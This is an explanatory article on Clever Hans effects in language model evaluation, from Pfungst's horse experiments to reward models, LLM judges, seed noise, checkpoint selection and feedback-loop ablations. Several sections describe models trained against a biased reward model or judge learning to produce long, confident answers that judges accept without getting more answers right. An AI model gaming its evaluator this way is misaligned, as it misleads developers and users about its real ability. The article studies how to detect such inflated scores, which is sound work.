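# Clever Hans effects and evaluator bias in evaluating language models

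## Clever Hans and the language model evaluator

A Clever Hans effect is a success that depends on a cue from the questioner, the evaluator or the test materials rather than on the ability being tested. The name comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in Berlin in the early 1900s, and psychologists have long used it as a warning about experiments on animals and people. Researchers who study language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, borrowed the term because they face a similar problem. When a model scores higher than its predecessor, they have to judge whether the model improved or whether something in the training or testing raised the score.

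### The commission of 1904

Hans belonged to Wilhelm von Osten, a former mathematics teacher who spent four years teaching him like a schoolchild, using wooden pins, a counting frame and rewards of bread and carrots. *Clever Hans* (Pfungst, 1911), written by the psychologist who eventually explained the performance, is the fullest record. Von Osten showed the horse free of charge in a courtyard. Hans answered by tapping his right forefoot. He added fractions, worked out calendar dates and spelled words using a table that turned each letter into a pair of numbers. He also answered other people when von Osten was away, so simple fraud seemed unlikely.

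In September 1904 thirteen men signed a report on Hans. They included a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and Carl Stumpf, who headed the university's Psychological Institute. They had asked only whether the questioner was helping the horse on purpose. Each man watched a different part of von Osten's body, such as the head or the right hand, and none of them saw any signals. They therefore ruled out tricks, along with the kinds of unintentional signs then familiar, and asked for a proper investigation. They took no position on whether the horse could think. The AI literature has sometimes misreported this. *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (2022) states that sixteen leading academics of the Prussian Academy of Sciences attested that Hans could solve mathematical problems at a human-like level. The printed report contains no such claim and carries thirteen names,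 only Stumpf's with a mention of the academy.

What the commission mostly did was watch. Skilled people watched closely and in good faith, and the cue got past them all.

### Taking away the answer, then the view

Pfungst, who worked under Stumpf, ran the decisive experiments that autumn. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer, and he alternated the two kinds of trial so that a tired or uncooperative horse could not explain the failures.

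To test reading, an experimenter held up number cards. Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in 8% of 49 when nobody present had seen the card. In one run, von Osten asked without knowing the numbers, and Hans tapped 14 for an 8 and 17 for a 10. He got both right as soon as von Osten knew them. To test arithmetic, von Osten whispered one number into the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so that only Hans could know the sum. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right. When the experimenters repeated each problem after sharing their numbers, he got 29 of 31.

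One series shows how easily such a control can fail. Asked for the weekday of various dates, Hans was right 4 times in 14, although the questioner did not know the answers. But the horse's keeper was standing by, and he later said that he had known those four, which fell within little more than a week of the experiment. He did not know the weekdays of more distant dates, and Hans got those wrong. Pfungst concluded that nobody present at such a test may know the answer, not just the questioner.

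So the horse needed something from the people around him. To find out which sense he used to detect it, Pfungst fitted him with blinders 15 centimetres square and had the questioner stand either in or out of his sight. Hans answered correctly in 89% of the 56 tests in which he saw the questioner and in 6% of the 35 in which he did not.

The signal was a movement of the head. After setting a problem, the questioner bent forward very slightly to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the expected number, the questioner relaxed and raised their head with a tiny jerk. Pfungst estimated that Hans drew back his foot about three tenths of a second later. Questioners did not have to intend these movements. In the laboratory, Pfungst took the horse's part, tapping with his hand while 25 people in turn concentrated on a number. Of these, 23 made the same movements, usually of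 less than a millimetre, and none worked out what he was looking for. Pfungst had made the movements himself before he knew about them, and even after discovering them he could still produce them involuntarily by concentrating on the number.

Pfungst's book reports that he could make Hans give wrong answers on demand by controlling his own head movements. Some modern accounts say he never managed this, and object that his case for head movement as the cue is therefore incomplete. In one test, he told Hans to tap 13, stayed bent forward until the count reached 20, and got 20 taps. In another, he asked for 3 plus 4, held still until 14, and got 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave the same result. Von Osten's spoken attempts to mislead the horse did fail. When he asked questions such as whether two times two was five, Hans tapped 4, and his admirers took this for independent thought. Pfungst's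 explanation is that a man who says "five" in such a sentence still has four in mind, and moves his head accordingly.

A few other incidents, in which Hans was right and the questioner wrong, were harder to explain. For example, Count zu Castell, a member of the commission, thought it was the seventh of September, but Hans tapped 8, the correct date. Pfungst could find records of only seven such cases. He suggests that in four of them the questioner was concentrating poorly and moved a tap or two late, which happened to give the right number. He concedes that the details of the other three are too thin to explain. This is reasoning after the fact, and weaker than the rest of the book. However, Pfungst also counted the mistakes that late movements produced. In one series of 40 tests with a nervous and distracted questioner, Hans tapped one too many 40% of the time. The few lucky cases impressed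 observers so much that they tended to overestimate how many there were. Seven such cases count for little beside a failure rate of 90% or more when nobody knew the answer.

### The blinders that were too small

Von Osten doubted that the horse would put up with the large blinders, so he first offered a slate to hold in front of the questioner's face, then a sort of bolster, then a smaller pair of blinders that stuck out at an angle and covered only the rear part of the horse's field of vision. Hans strained to see past whatever was in his way, so the experimenters often could not tell whether he had glimpsed the questioner. Pfungst put those trials in a separate category.

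| Share of correct answers | Questioner not seen | Questioner seen | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small blinders | 24% of 25 tests | 82% of 44 | 72% of 39 |
| Large blinders | 6% of 35 tests | 89% of 56 | 18% of 11 |

Von Osten counted the undecided trials as trials in which the horse could not see. With the small blinders, this count gives about 34 correct answers out of 64, or 53%, far above anything Hans achieved when nobody knew the answer. Several observers concluded, as one would from this figure, that Hans did not need visual signs. A Berlin newspaper was still reporting successes with blinders days after Stumpf had published the explanation.

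The mistake is visible in the results. Hans answered 72% of the undecided trials correctly, which is much closer to his rate on the "seen" trials than on the "not seen" ones. If the undecided trials were a mixture of the two, he must have seen the questioner in about five out of six of them. Even the 24% is suspiciously high compared with the 6% for the large blinders, though the samples are small. With the large blinders, it hardly matters how the doubtful cases are classified, since adding them to the "not seen" column gives 4 correct out of 46, or 9%.

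A control that removes most of a cue can do more harm than no control, because the remaining success looks like proof of ability. Anyone who reports that a score held up after a cue was removed needs separate evidence that the cue was completely gone, and must not count trials where this is uncertain as cue-free.

### When the experimenter expects a result

Psychologists treat Hans as the classic case of the observer-expectancy effect, in which an experimenter's expectations change the outcome of the experiment. The expectations can change how the subject behaves, as they did with the horse, or change only what the observer records.

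*Stop Fooling Yourself! (Diagnosing and Treating Confirmation Bias)* (Born, 2024) describes two experiments in which students' expectations affected their results. In the 1960s, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and his colleagues gave students rats to train and told them that the rats had been bred to be "bright" or "dull". The rats had actually been assigned at random from one colony. Students with "bright" rats got better performance from them, and the difference was significant (p = 0.02) once the researchers pooled five classes. The students may have handled the rats differently, scored them differently, or both. The second experiment isolated the scoring. Researchers showed 157 veterinary students two videos of pigs and said that the pigs in one had been bred to be sociable. The videos were the same except that one was mirrored and slightly changed in brightness. The students recorded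 more friendly and fewer hostile acts among the supposedly sociable pigs, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations.

People are as open to cues as horses. In *Behavioral Priming*, Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012) tried to replicate a famous finding that people walk more slowly after reading words associated with old age. They found no effect when they used automatic timing and a larger sample. When they then manipulated what the experimenters believed, participants walked more slowly only if the experimenter expected them to.

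Researchers who know the story of Clever Hans can still make the same mistake. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that papers on animal cognition still pass peer review when the same experimenter sets up the choice, watches the animal make it and records the result. Tests of language models may be run in a similar way, with one person writing the prompt, reading the answer, deciding whether to try again and grading the answer.

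### How developers train and score a language model

A language model takes a text, called the prompt, and produces a continuation, treated here as its answer. Writers on training call the model a policy. Lambert (2025), in the *Definitions & Background* chapter of *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (online as the RLHF Book), defines a policy as a probability distribution over possible completions, written π(y | x) for a completion y and a prompt x. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine this distribution, to make some answers more likely and others less likely.

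Which answers should become likelier is for an evaluator to say. The term covers whatever scores an answer: a person, a model or a program. People came first. They compare answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer, but Calvin University's *Training Pipeline*, a set of course slides, lists the drawbacks: human ranking is slow and expensive, and raters disagree. Developers therefore train a second model, the reward model, to predict the human choices. In the common design it gives each answer a single number r, and the predicted probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

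1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

Equal scores mean an even chance, a lead of one point means about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%. Reinforcement learning, which trains by trial and reward, then shifts the policy towards answers with a higher r, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. According to Calvin University's slides, a reward model is appealing because it can score answers no human ever saw. This is also risky, because scores for unfamiliar answers are extrapolated from old comparisons, and the policy keeps producing such answers during training.

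A judge, which does a similar job with less preparation, is a language model prompted to grade an answer or choose between two. A verifier is a program or model that checks whether an answer is correct, such as a set of tests that a piece of code has to pass. A sound verifier never errs, but many verifiers are not sound. For example, code can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests don't cover. Where answers are checkable, developers can use the verifier's result as the reward instead of human preferences.

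Evaluators can also raise a model's score without further training of the model. In best-of-N, the model draws N answers to a question and an evaluator keeps the one it scores highest. The RLHF Book discusses this method together with rejection sampling, which uses a similar selection step. If a model gets a question right three times in ten, five independent draws will include at least one right answer about 83% of the time. A sound verifier will pick out a right answer when there is one, raising the score from 30% to about 83%.

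The score that the public usually hears about comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a fixed scoring method. Some benchmarks compare each answer with a known solution or run it against a test. Others use a judge to mark the answers, so any flaws in the judge's marking affect the scores.

### Three ways in for a cue

The most literal parallel with Hans is help that reaches the model while it is answering. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, uses the horse's name for a familiar way of working with a chatbot. A person who knows the solution reads the model's attempt, objects or drops a hint, and repeats this until the answer is right. The model may only be guessing while the person steers, perhaps without meaning to, and Kambhampati credits the person for the accuracy. He would ask who certifies the final answer, and whether the repeated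 prompts add knowledge of the problem or merely urge the model to try again. But even a bare "try again" adds information, because it implies that the last answer was wrong. On a multiple-choice question with four options, three such messages can rule out every wrong answer. Kambhampati's verdict that language models cannot plan was about models up to GPT-4, but the question of who supplied the answer applies to later models too.

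A cue can also enter through the features that an evaluator happens to reward. The RLHF Book describes tuning on human preferences as largely a matter of style, using reward models as proxies for the true objective. Suppose a reward model gives higher scores to long and confident answers because the people whose preferences it was trained on tended to favor them. Training will then make answers longer and more confident, and the score will rise whether or not more of them are correct. A judge with the same bias will also rate the new answers higher. Human raters are susceptible too, especially if they know which answer came from the new model.

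The remaining route is through the test materials. The model may have seen the questions and their answers in its training data, which researchers call contamination, or found the solution in a file while working on the task. The wording of the questions can also be enough to give away the answers. *Leaving the barn door open for Clever Hans* (2024) reports that simple features of benchmark questions predict the answers. No person or evaluator has to do anything during the test, so checking those involved will not reveal the problem.

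### Where the horse is a poor guide

Hans answered correctly because he was cued by someone who knew the solution, so only the explanation for his success was wrong. Hints from an informed person and leaked solutions work the same way with language models. An evaluator that favors length or confidence creates a different problem, because it can give a false answer a high score. Checking the answers would not have exposed the cueing of Hans, but it can expose a good deal in a model trained to maximize a judge's scores.

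Hans also contributed nothing to the arithmetic, since von Osten could have done every sum alone. By contrast, a verifier that can check whether a program is correct usually cannot write one, so a model that proposes candidates and a verifier that rejects the bad ones may together solve problems that neither could solve alone. Kambhampati recommends this arrangement, provided the verifier is sound. The combined system has a real ability, but it would be a mistake to credit that ability to the model alone.

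The last difference is whether the learned behaviour persists without the evaluator. In his report of December 1904, which Pfungst reprints, Stumpf reasoned that Hans had learned to watch for the movement over years of being rewarded with bread and carrots. Von Osten meant to reward arithmetic but in practice rewarded attention to his own head. This resembles training against a reward model quite closely. But Hans needed to see the signal each time, and he stopped answering correctly as soon as a large enough blinder blocked his view. A policy trained against a reward model needs no such signal, because training has already changed its parameters, and it will keep producing the favoured kind of answer with the reward model switched off. In a test modelled on the blinders, its behaviour would not change, and the evaluator could accept it as genuine. Sometimes it would be genuine, since training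 on rewards can also teach a model to solve problems it could not solve before. To tell whether the model has learned to solve the problems or only to produce answers the reward model favours, someone has to score the answers by a standard that the training did not use.

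## Stating the claimed gain and tracing the evaluator's part in it

An evaluator who wants to score a model by a standard not used in its training needs to know which standards were used. The claim "the model improved" omits this and nearly everything else a reader would need to check it. A testable claim specifies the model, any helpers it had while answering, the questions, the scoring method, and the baseline, which is the system the new one is supposed to beat.

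The 2025 paper *Spurious Rewards* made a well-known claim that reinforcement learning with random rewards raised the score of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, by 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. This means that the trained model, working alone, gave the known answer that much more often than the same model did before training, under the same conditions. If the trained model had drawn sixteen answers and let a verifier pick one, the baseline would have needed sixteen draws and the same verifier. Otherwise some of the gain would have come from the extra draws and the verifier. The weak point in the paper's comparison was the baseline.

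### Weak baselines and lucky seeds

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including this one. They compared each paper's score for the untrained model with the score from the model's developers or from a standardised retest. In most of the papers the starting score was too low, and in several the trained model did worse than the untrained model did when properly tested. The likely causes were a prompt format that did not suit the model, a program that failed to find the answer in the text, an unusual temperature (the setting for how randomly the model picks its words), or a length limit that cut answers short.

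*Spurious Rewards* reported a score of about 49% on MATH-500 for the untrained model. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured 64.3%. From that starting point, random rewards would have added about 6 points instead of the reported 21.

However, the critics compared figures from different papers and did not retest the trained models. Better settings might have raised the trained model's score too, leaving the gain intact. The critics showed that the 21-point gain was unproven, but they did not show that it was false. Settling the question would require running both models in the same setup, each with the settings that suit it best.

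Even with a fair baseline, the difference may be luck. A language model usually picks its words partly at random, and a number called the seed fixes those choices, so the same model can get a different score with each seed. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran nine models with 20 seeds each on three mathematics benchmarks. One of these, AIME'24, has only 30 questions, taken from an American school competition, so each is worth 3.3 points. Scores on it varied by up to 15 points with the seed alone. Running the same model on a different computer cluster could shift its score by up to 8 points.

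They then retested published models in the same setup. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds for a DeepSeek model and for five versions of it that other groups had trained further with reinforcement learning.

| Model | AIME'24 (%) | AIME'25 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B (baseline) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 ± 7.7 | 22.7 ± 5.6 |
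| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

Open-RS's developers had reported gains of 10% to 15% on several benchmarks, but the retest found no significant improvement. FastCuRL did well on the 2024 questions but less well on the 2025 ones. Only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. However, reinforcement learning often produced large and significant gains when trainers started from a base model, one that had not yet had this kind of tuning. Oat-Zero, for example, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 from 64.3% to 79.4%.

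All of these are small models from 2025 or earlier, but a test of 30 questions is just as noisy for a newer model. Hochlehnert and colleagues ask for at least ten seeds on benchmarks this small, with the standard deviation reported beside the mean. Extra seeds do not make up for the small number of questions. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

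### Five places to look for the evaluator

A gain that passes these checks may still come from an evaluator that favours the new model's answers. To find out, a reader can trace the work from the raw data to the published figure and identify what scored the answers at each stage.

1. Data filtering: did a judge or reward model choose or write any of the training examples? A model that learns from answers a judge approved picks up that judge's preferences before any reinforcement learning begins.
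2. Training reward: what supplied the reward? If it was a reward model, who or what made the comparisons behind it?
3. Checkpoint choice: developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as training goes on. Whose scores decided which copy to keep?
4. Answer selection: during the test, did anything choose among several drafts or send one back for revision?
5. Final scoring: what produced the published figure, and does it, or a close relative of it, appear in any of the earlier answers?

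A developer can answer all five honestly and still miss an overlap, because similar tools go by different names. *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (Gehrmann, 2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics both score a text's quality, although developers train on the reward model's score and report the metric's. Yet citations between the two research fields make up less than 10% of the papers they cite. Gehrmann tried a small translation metric from 2022 on a reward-model benchmark whose creators had left it out. At picking the better of two English-to-Chinese translations, the metric scored 86%, against 80% for GPT-4o, but on Chinese-to-English it scored 59%, against 77%.

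The two kinds of tool also share faults. Besides the bias towards long and confident answers, Gehrmann's survey lists studies in which they favour style over content or change their verdict with the order of the answers. Swapping the reward model for a judge in the final test therefore does not guarantee an independent check. In Gehrmann's own figures, several language models judging whether a summary was faithful to its source article matched the human label about 70% to 74% of the time. Two of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other in 89% of cases. Two judges that were each right 72% of the time and made their mistakes independently would agree in only about 60%. Some of the shared "mistakes" may be errors in the human labels, since human raters agreed with each other only 73% of the time, but a second judge is worth less than it seems if it tends to err where the first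 one does.

Gehrmann wants the two fields to share their methods but does not want one tool to serve both purposes, because a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law).

### What a judge's score measures

How much can a flawed judge add to a score? Suppose that a share p of a model's answers is correct. The judge accepts correct answers at a rate h and wrong answers at a rate f. Accepted correct answers then make up hp of the total. The wrong answers make up 1 − p, and the judge lets through a share f of them, which adds f(1 − p). The observed score is the sum:

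s = hp + f(1 − p)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same relation. Suppose a model gets 20 answers in 100 right, and the judge has h = 0.95 and f = 0.05. The judge accepts 19 of the 20 correct answers and 4 of the 80 wrong ones, for a score of 23%. After training, the model still gets 20 right, but f has risen to 0.30. The judge again accepts 19 correct answers but now accepts 24 wrong ones, so the score rises to 43% although the model is no better at the task.

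This can happen even if the judge stays the same. The rate f depends on the wrong answers as well as on the judge, and training against a judge rewards the wrong answers it accepts. The effect can be larger when true accuracy is lower, because a rise in f applies to all the wrong answers, and there are more of them.

Since the formula is so simple, it is tempting to run it backwards. Solving for p gives

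p = (s − f) / (h − f)

This works for the untrained model, where (0.23 − 0.05) / 0.90 is 20%. But someone who measured the judge's error rates before training and applies them to the new score gets (0.43 − 0.05) / 0.90, or 42%. The correction has increased the false gain from 20 points to 22 and made it look carefully analyzed. With the new f, the result is (0.43 − 0.30) / 0.65, which is 20% again. So someone has to measure the judge's error rates separately for each model, by checking a fresh sample of its answers by hand.

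Lee and colleagues assume that a judge's error rates depend only on whether an answer is correct, and therefore carry over from one set of answers to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a case where the rates don't carry over. On biology questions with known answers, Google's Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B, but the judge, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one shared pair of error rates widened this gap to 33.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of 19 to 49. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones (h − f was 0.09, against 0.38 for Qwen), and dividing by a small h − f magnifies any mismatch in error rates. Using separate error rates for each model removed the false certainty, but the interval then ran from Gemma being 64 points behind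 to 53 ahead, too wide to show which model was more accurate.

They may not be worth the trouble with a better one either. Suppose graders hand-check 200 random answers from the trained model in the example. Using those labels to correct the judge leaves a margin of error of about 9 points either way, by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, even if the judge has scored an unlimited number of answers. Counting how many of the 200 are correct leaves a margin of 5.5 points. With the original f of 0.05, the correction would have given a smaller margin, about 3.4 points. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on human votes between pairs of chatbot answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to beat hand grading alone, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

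The formula also applies to programs that compare answers with a known solution. These rarely accept a wrong answer, but they can reject a correct one written in an unexpected format, which lowers h. If this were the only reason for the low baseline in *Spurious Rewards*, h would have been about 0.76, which would lower a score of 64% to 49%. Training that taught the model only the expected format would then have raised its score by 15 points.

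### Choosing the winner with the score that reports it

Choosing the checkpoint with the highest score inflates the reported result, even when the judge is perfect. Suppose a developer saves 16 checkpoints, each with a true accuracy of 50%, and tests them on 100 questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard error of 5 points. The highest of 16 independent scores is on average 1.77 standard errors above the true value, so the winner will score about 59%. With four checkpoints, the factor is 1.03 and the winner will score about 55%. Neither winner is actually better than a 50% baseline, and each should score about 50% on 100 new questions. Checkpoints from one training run tend to get the same questions right and wrong, so the real inflation is smaller, though not zero.

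The same problem arises when choosing prompts. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that trying several prompts doesn't change the model's parameters, but the best prompt's score is still too high if the same labelled data is used to choose the prompt and to score it.

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in small Qwen models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a new version if it scored better. When the models used 16 questions to choose between versions, the final score on those questions was 13 to 20 points higher than the accuracy on 600 questions not used for selection. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Hu and Tang found the same effect in GEPA, a widely used program for improving prompts. Using 16 questions for selection, GEPA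 recorded an improvement of 18.8 points at sorting bank customers' queries, but the real improvement was 1.2 points. On school mathematics, it recorded an improvement of 6.2 points, but accuracy had fallen by 0.9. Hu and Tang suggest scoring the first and last versions on questions never used for selection. Using 64 such questions removed the average bias, but single estimates were still off by about 6 points, which is as large as many real gains.

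Public leaderboards select in this way too, since the top model is there partly through luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, estimate that the leading score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, was 0.9 points too high in a field of 173 models. The record rose 13 times in 2025, 7 of those times by less than 0.9 points. Developers can add to the effect by entering several versions and publishing only the best. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 private versions from Meta on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes, before one release. The researchers also entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069. The difference was well within the margin of error, but four other models ranked between them.

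New questions remove this kind of luck but not a judge's bias. If a developer picks the checkpoint that a judge rates highest, and the same judge then marks that checkpoint's answers to new questions, f will still be 0.30 and the score still 43%.

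## Removing the verifier, reward model or hint at answer time

Some evaluators help while the model is answering, by choosing among its drafts or sending one back. This kind of help is the easiest to test for, because a tester can remove the evaluator and measure how far the score falls. Pfungst tested Clever Hans in a similar way, by comparing questioners who knew the answer with questioners who did not.

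Removing the whole feedback loop at once shows little about why the model's score falls. The loop gives the model extra attempts, a checker that recognises a right answer, notice that an answer was wrong, and sometimes a description of the mistake. Losing any of these could explain the lower score. The tester has to remove them one at a time, which researchers call an ablation, and allow the same number of attempts, k, in every version of the experiment (every arm).

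| Arm | What happens | What the difference from the arm above isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | The model answers k times and submits its most common answer | |
| Repeated sampling | The model gets the same prompt k times, and the evaluator only picks an answer or stops at one it accepts | The evaluator's ability to recognise a right answer |
| Bare notice | After each rejected answer, the model sees its earlier attempts and a message such as "wrong, try again" | What the model can do with the news that it failed |
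| Critic without the answer key | A critic who knows only the question adds comments | Diagnosis that needs no knowledge of the answer |
| Critic with the answer key | The critic has also seen the answer or the grading criteria | Information that comes from the key |

Voting doesn't work well for essays and programs, so the first arm has to be a single answer for those tasks, and the step to repeated sampling then includes the benefit of extra tries. In the lower four arms, the evaluator also protects right answers by stopping the loop before the model can change them to wrong ones. A gain from bare notices is the closest result in the table to self-correction, because the model isn't told what was wrong, but it still depends on something outside the model to identify wrong answers.

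### GPT-4 and the Game of 24

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, ran most of these arms on GPT-4, using 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the model combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, it colours the points of a network so that no two connected points share a colour. In Blocksworld, it plans how to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. A program can soundly check any answer to these problems. The feedback loops ran for up to 15 rounds.

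| Problems solved (%) | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| GPT-4 checks and criticises itself | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| 15 samples, sound verifier | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| 25 samples, sound verifier | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Verifier says only right or wrong | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
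| Verifier also names the first error | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |
| Verifier names every error | not run | 34 | 83 | 6 |

In the Game of 24, GPT-4 did best, at 42%, when it was asked the same question up to 25 times and the verifier stopped at a right answer. With 15 attempts, it scored 36% when told that its answers were wrong and 28% when simply asked again, a difference that chance could easily produce with 100 problems. Feedback also did about as well as plain repetition in graph colouring and Mystery Blocksworld. Most of the improvement in these three domains therefore came from having a verifier that could recognise a correct guess.

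In Stechly and colleagues' Blocksworld tests, GPT-4 solved 87% of the problems when the verifier identified the first faulty step in a plan, compared with 68% with 15 samples and 60% when it was told only that its plan was wrong. The 19-point gap between the first two results is more than three standard errors, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that the content of the feedback matters little. GPT-4 could apparently repair a plan once it knew where the plan failed.

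Self-critique did so badly elsewhere because GPT-4 could not reliably tell right answers from wrong ones. In a separate test, it rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings and accepted 25 of 382 wrong ones. In the notation of the previous section, h was 0.04 and f was 0.07, so its approval was no sign that a colouring was right. The loop discarded good answers and ran out of time on worse ones. In Blocksworld, where h was 0.85 and f was 0.19, self-critique raised the score from 40% to 55%.

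It is tempting to save money by calculating the repeated-sampling arm instead of running it. If every attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, and at least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

For p = 0.05 and k = 15, the formula gives 54%, but GPT-4 reached only 28%. This is likely in part because problems differ in difficulty. A model that always solves one problem in twenty and never solves the rest also averages 5%, but it stays at 5% after 15 tries. Any variation in difficulty lowers the result below what the formula predicts. The 5% estimate may also be too high, since it is based on only five solved problems. If the true rate were 2.2% on every problem, the formula would give 28% after 15 tries and 43% after 25, almost exactly matching the actual results. The Game of 24 results cannot separate these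 explanations, but the Blocksworld results can. A 40% success rate on every Blocksworld problem would give over 99.9% after 15 tries, but the actual figure was 68%, so there must have been problems that GPT-4 hardly ever solved.

A tester who trusted the formula would have compared 36% for bare notices with a predicted 54%, and concluded that the notices did harm.

### When the answer key stops the loop

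Several early papers reported that language models could correct their own reasoning. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that some of these papers had used the correct answers to decide when to stop, so the model tried again only if its answer was wrong. With this help and up to two rounds of correction, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. When GPT-3.5 had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer, its accuracy fell to 41.8% instead. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% with the correct answers and fell to 89.0% without them.

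The gain on CommonSenseQA needed hardly any reasoning. Each question has five options, so replacing each rejected answer with a random guess among the remaining options would correct half of the wrong answers in two rounds and raise accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%.

Huang and colleagues identified two other faults, one of which was an unequal number of attempts. Three copies of a ChatGPT model that debated GSM8K problems for two rounds scored 83.0%, compared with 76.7% for a single answer. But the debate used nine responses, and a majority vote among nine independent responses scored 88.2%.

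The remaining fault was a hint in the feedback. In one task, a model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given concepts. The original prompt didn't make clear that all of them had to appear, but the feedback prompt included an instruction to find and add any that were missing. With these prompts, self-correction raised GPT-3.5's coverage of the concepts from 53.0% to 61.1%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, coverage was 81.8% before self-correction and 75.1% after. The first prompt in every arm of an ablation should therefore contain the full task description.

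### When a person supplies the feedback

People who coax an answer out of a chatbot run the same loop informally. Kambhampati, who likens this practice to Clever Hans, asks in a column for Communications of the ACM how the method helps when the person doesn't know the answer either. This suggests a test in which one person prompts the model knowing the solution and another prompts it without knowing, for the same number of turns. If only the first gets good answers, that person was steering the model. A stricter test uses a script that sends the same messages after every answer, right or wrong, so that a request to try again doesn't reveal whether the answer was correct.

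Human feedback can raise a model's score substantially. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 repaired code successfully 33.3% of the time with its own feedback and 52.6% of the time with human feedback. The additional 19 percentage points came from the human feedback, not from GPT-4's ability to find its own mistakes.

Kambhampati also doubts that models can do without the person. He says the hope that they can criticise themselves assumes that checking an answer is easier than finding one. This is true of many computational problems, but he thinks it is irrelevant to a model that retrieves plausible answers from memory instead of working them out. GPT-4's judgements of graph colouring solutions fit his view, though its judgements of Blocksworld plans fit it less well. Both results are old, and results from newer models are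 more mixed.

### What newer models do with feedback

Yen, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran the fullest recent version of the ablation in *Seq@K*. They gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, five attempts at each of 30 tasks that require specialist knowledge. In one task, the model reviews a podcast for ethical problems under 18 requirements. A grading model marks each requirement separately. The researchers took the requirements that a model's first attempt failed and counted how many it met in its best later attempt.

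| What the model received between attempts | Failed requirements repaired |
|---|---|
| Nothing, not even its earlier answers | 36.5% |
| Its earlier answers and a notice that they had failed | 34.4% |
| Comments from a critic who had not seen the grading criteria | 36.8% |
| Comments from a critic who had seen them | 73.8% |

The models fixed a third of their failures after being told only that they had failed (second row), but they fixed about as many by starting afresh (top row), so the second row alone isn't evidence of self-correction. The difference, notices minus fresh starts, was −2.1 points (95% interval −11.5 to +5.8), so a modest benefit or a larger harm from the notices remains possible. The uninformed critic also added no measurable benefit.

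The repair rate was twice as high with the informed critic as with the uninformed one. This comparison is confounded for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, because the informed critic gave them instructions while the uninformed one asked leading questions. For the other three models, both critics asked questions, and the informed one was still ahead by 28 to 42 points. It passed on knowledge of what the grader required. In one task, a fitness coach for women had to turn down a man and give his gender as the reason. DeepSeek V4 Pro turned him down every time but never met the requirement about the reason.

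The result was different for programming. Yen and colleagues tested four models on 45 coding problems from MBPP Pro and 40 from HumanEval Pro, again with five attempts. The table gives the percentage solved on each set.

| MBPP Pro / HumanEval Pro | Independent attempts | Bare failure notices | Failed tests shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63.7 / 35.8 | 80.7 / 61.7 | 98.5 / 97.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 52.6 / 25.0 | 62.2 / 33.3 | 97.8 / 89.2 |
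| DeepSeek V3.2 | 59.3 / 34.2 | 58.5 / 37.5 | 77.0 / 57.5 |
| Qwen3 Coder Flash | 45.2 / 32.5 | 48.1 / 32.5 | 67.4 / 45.8 |

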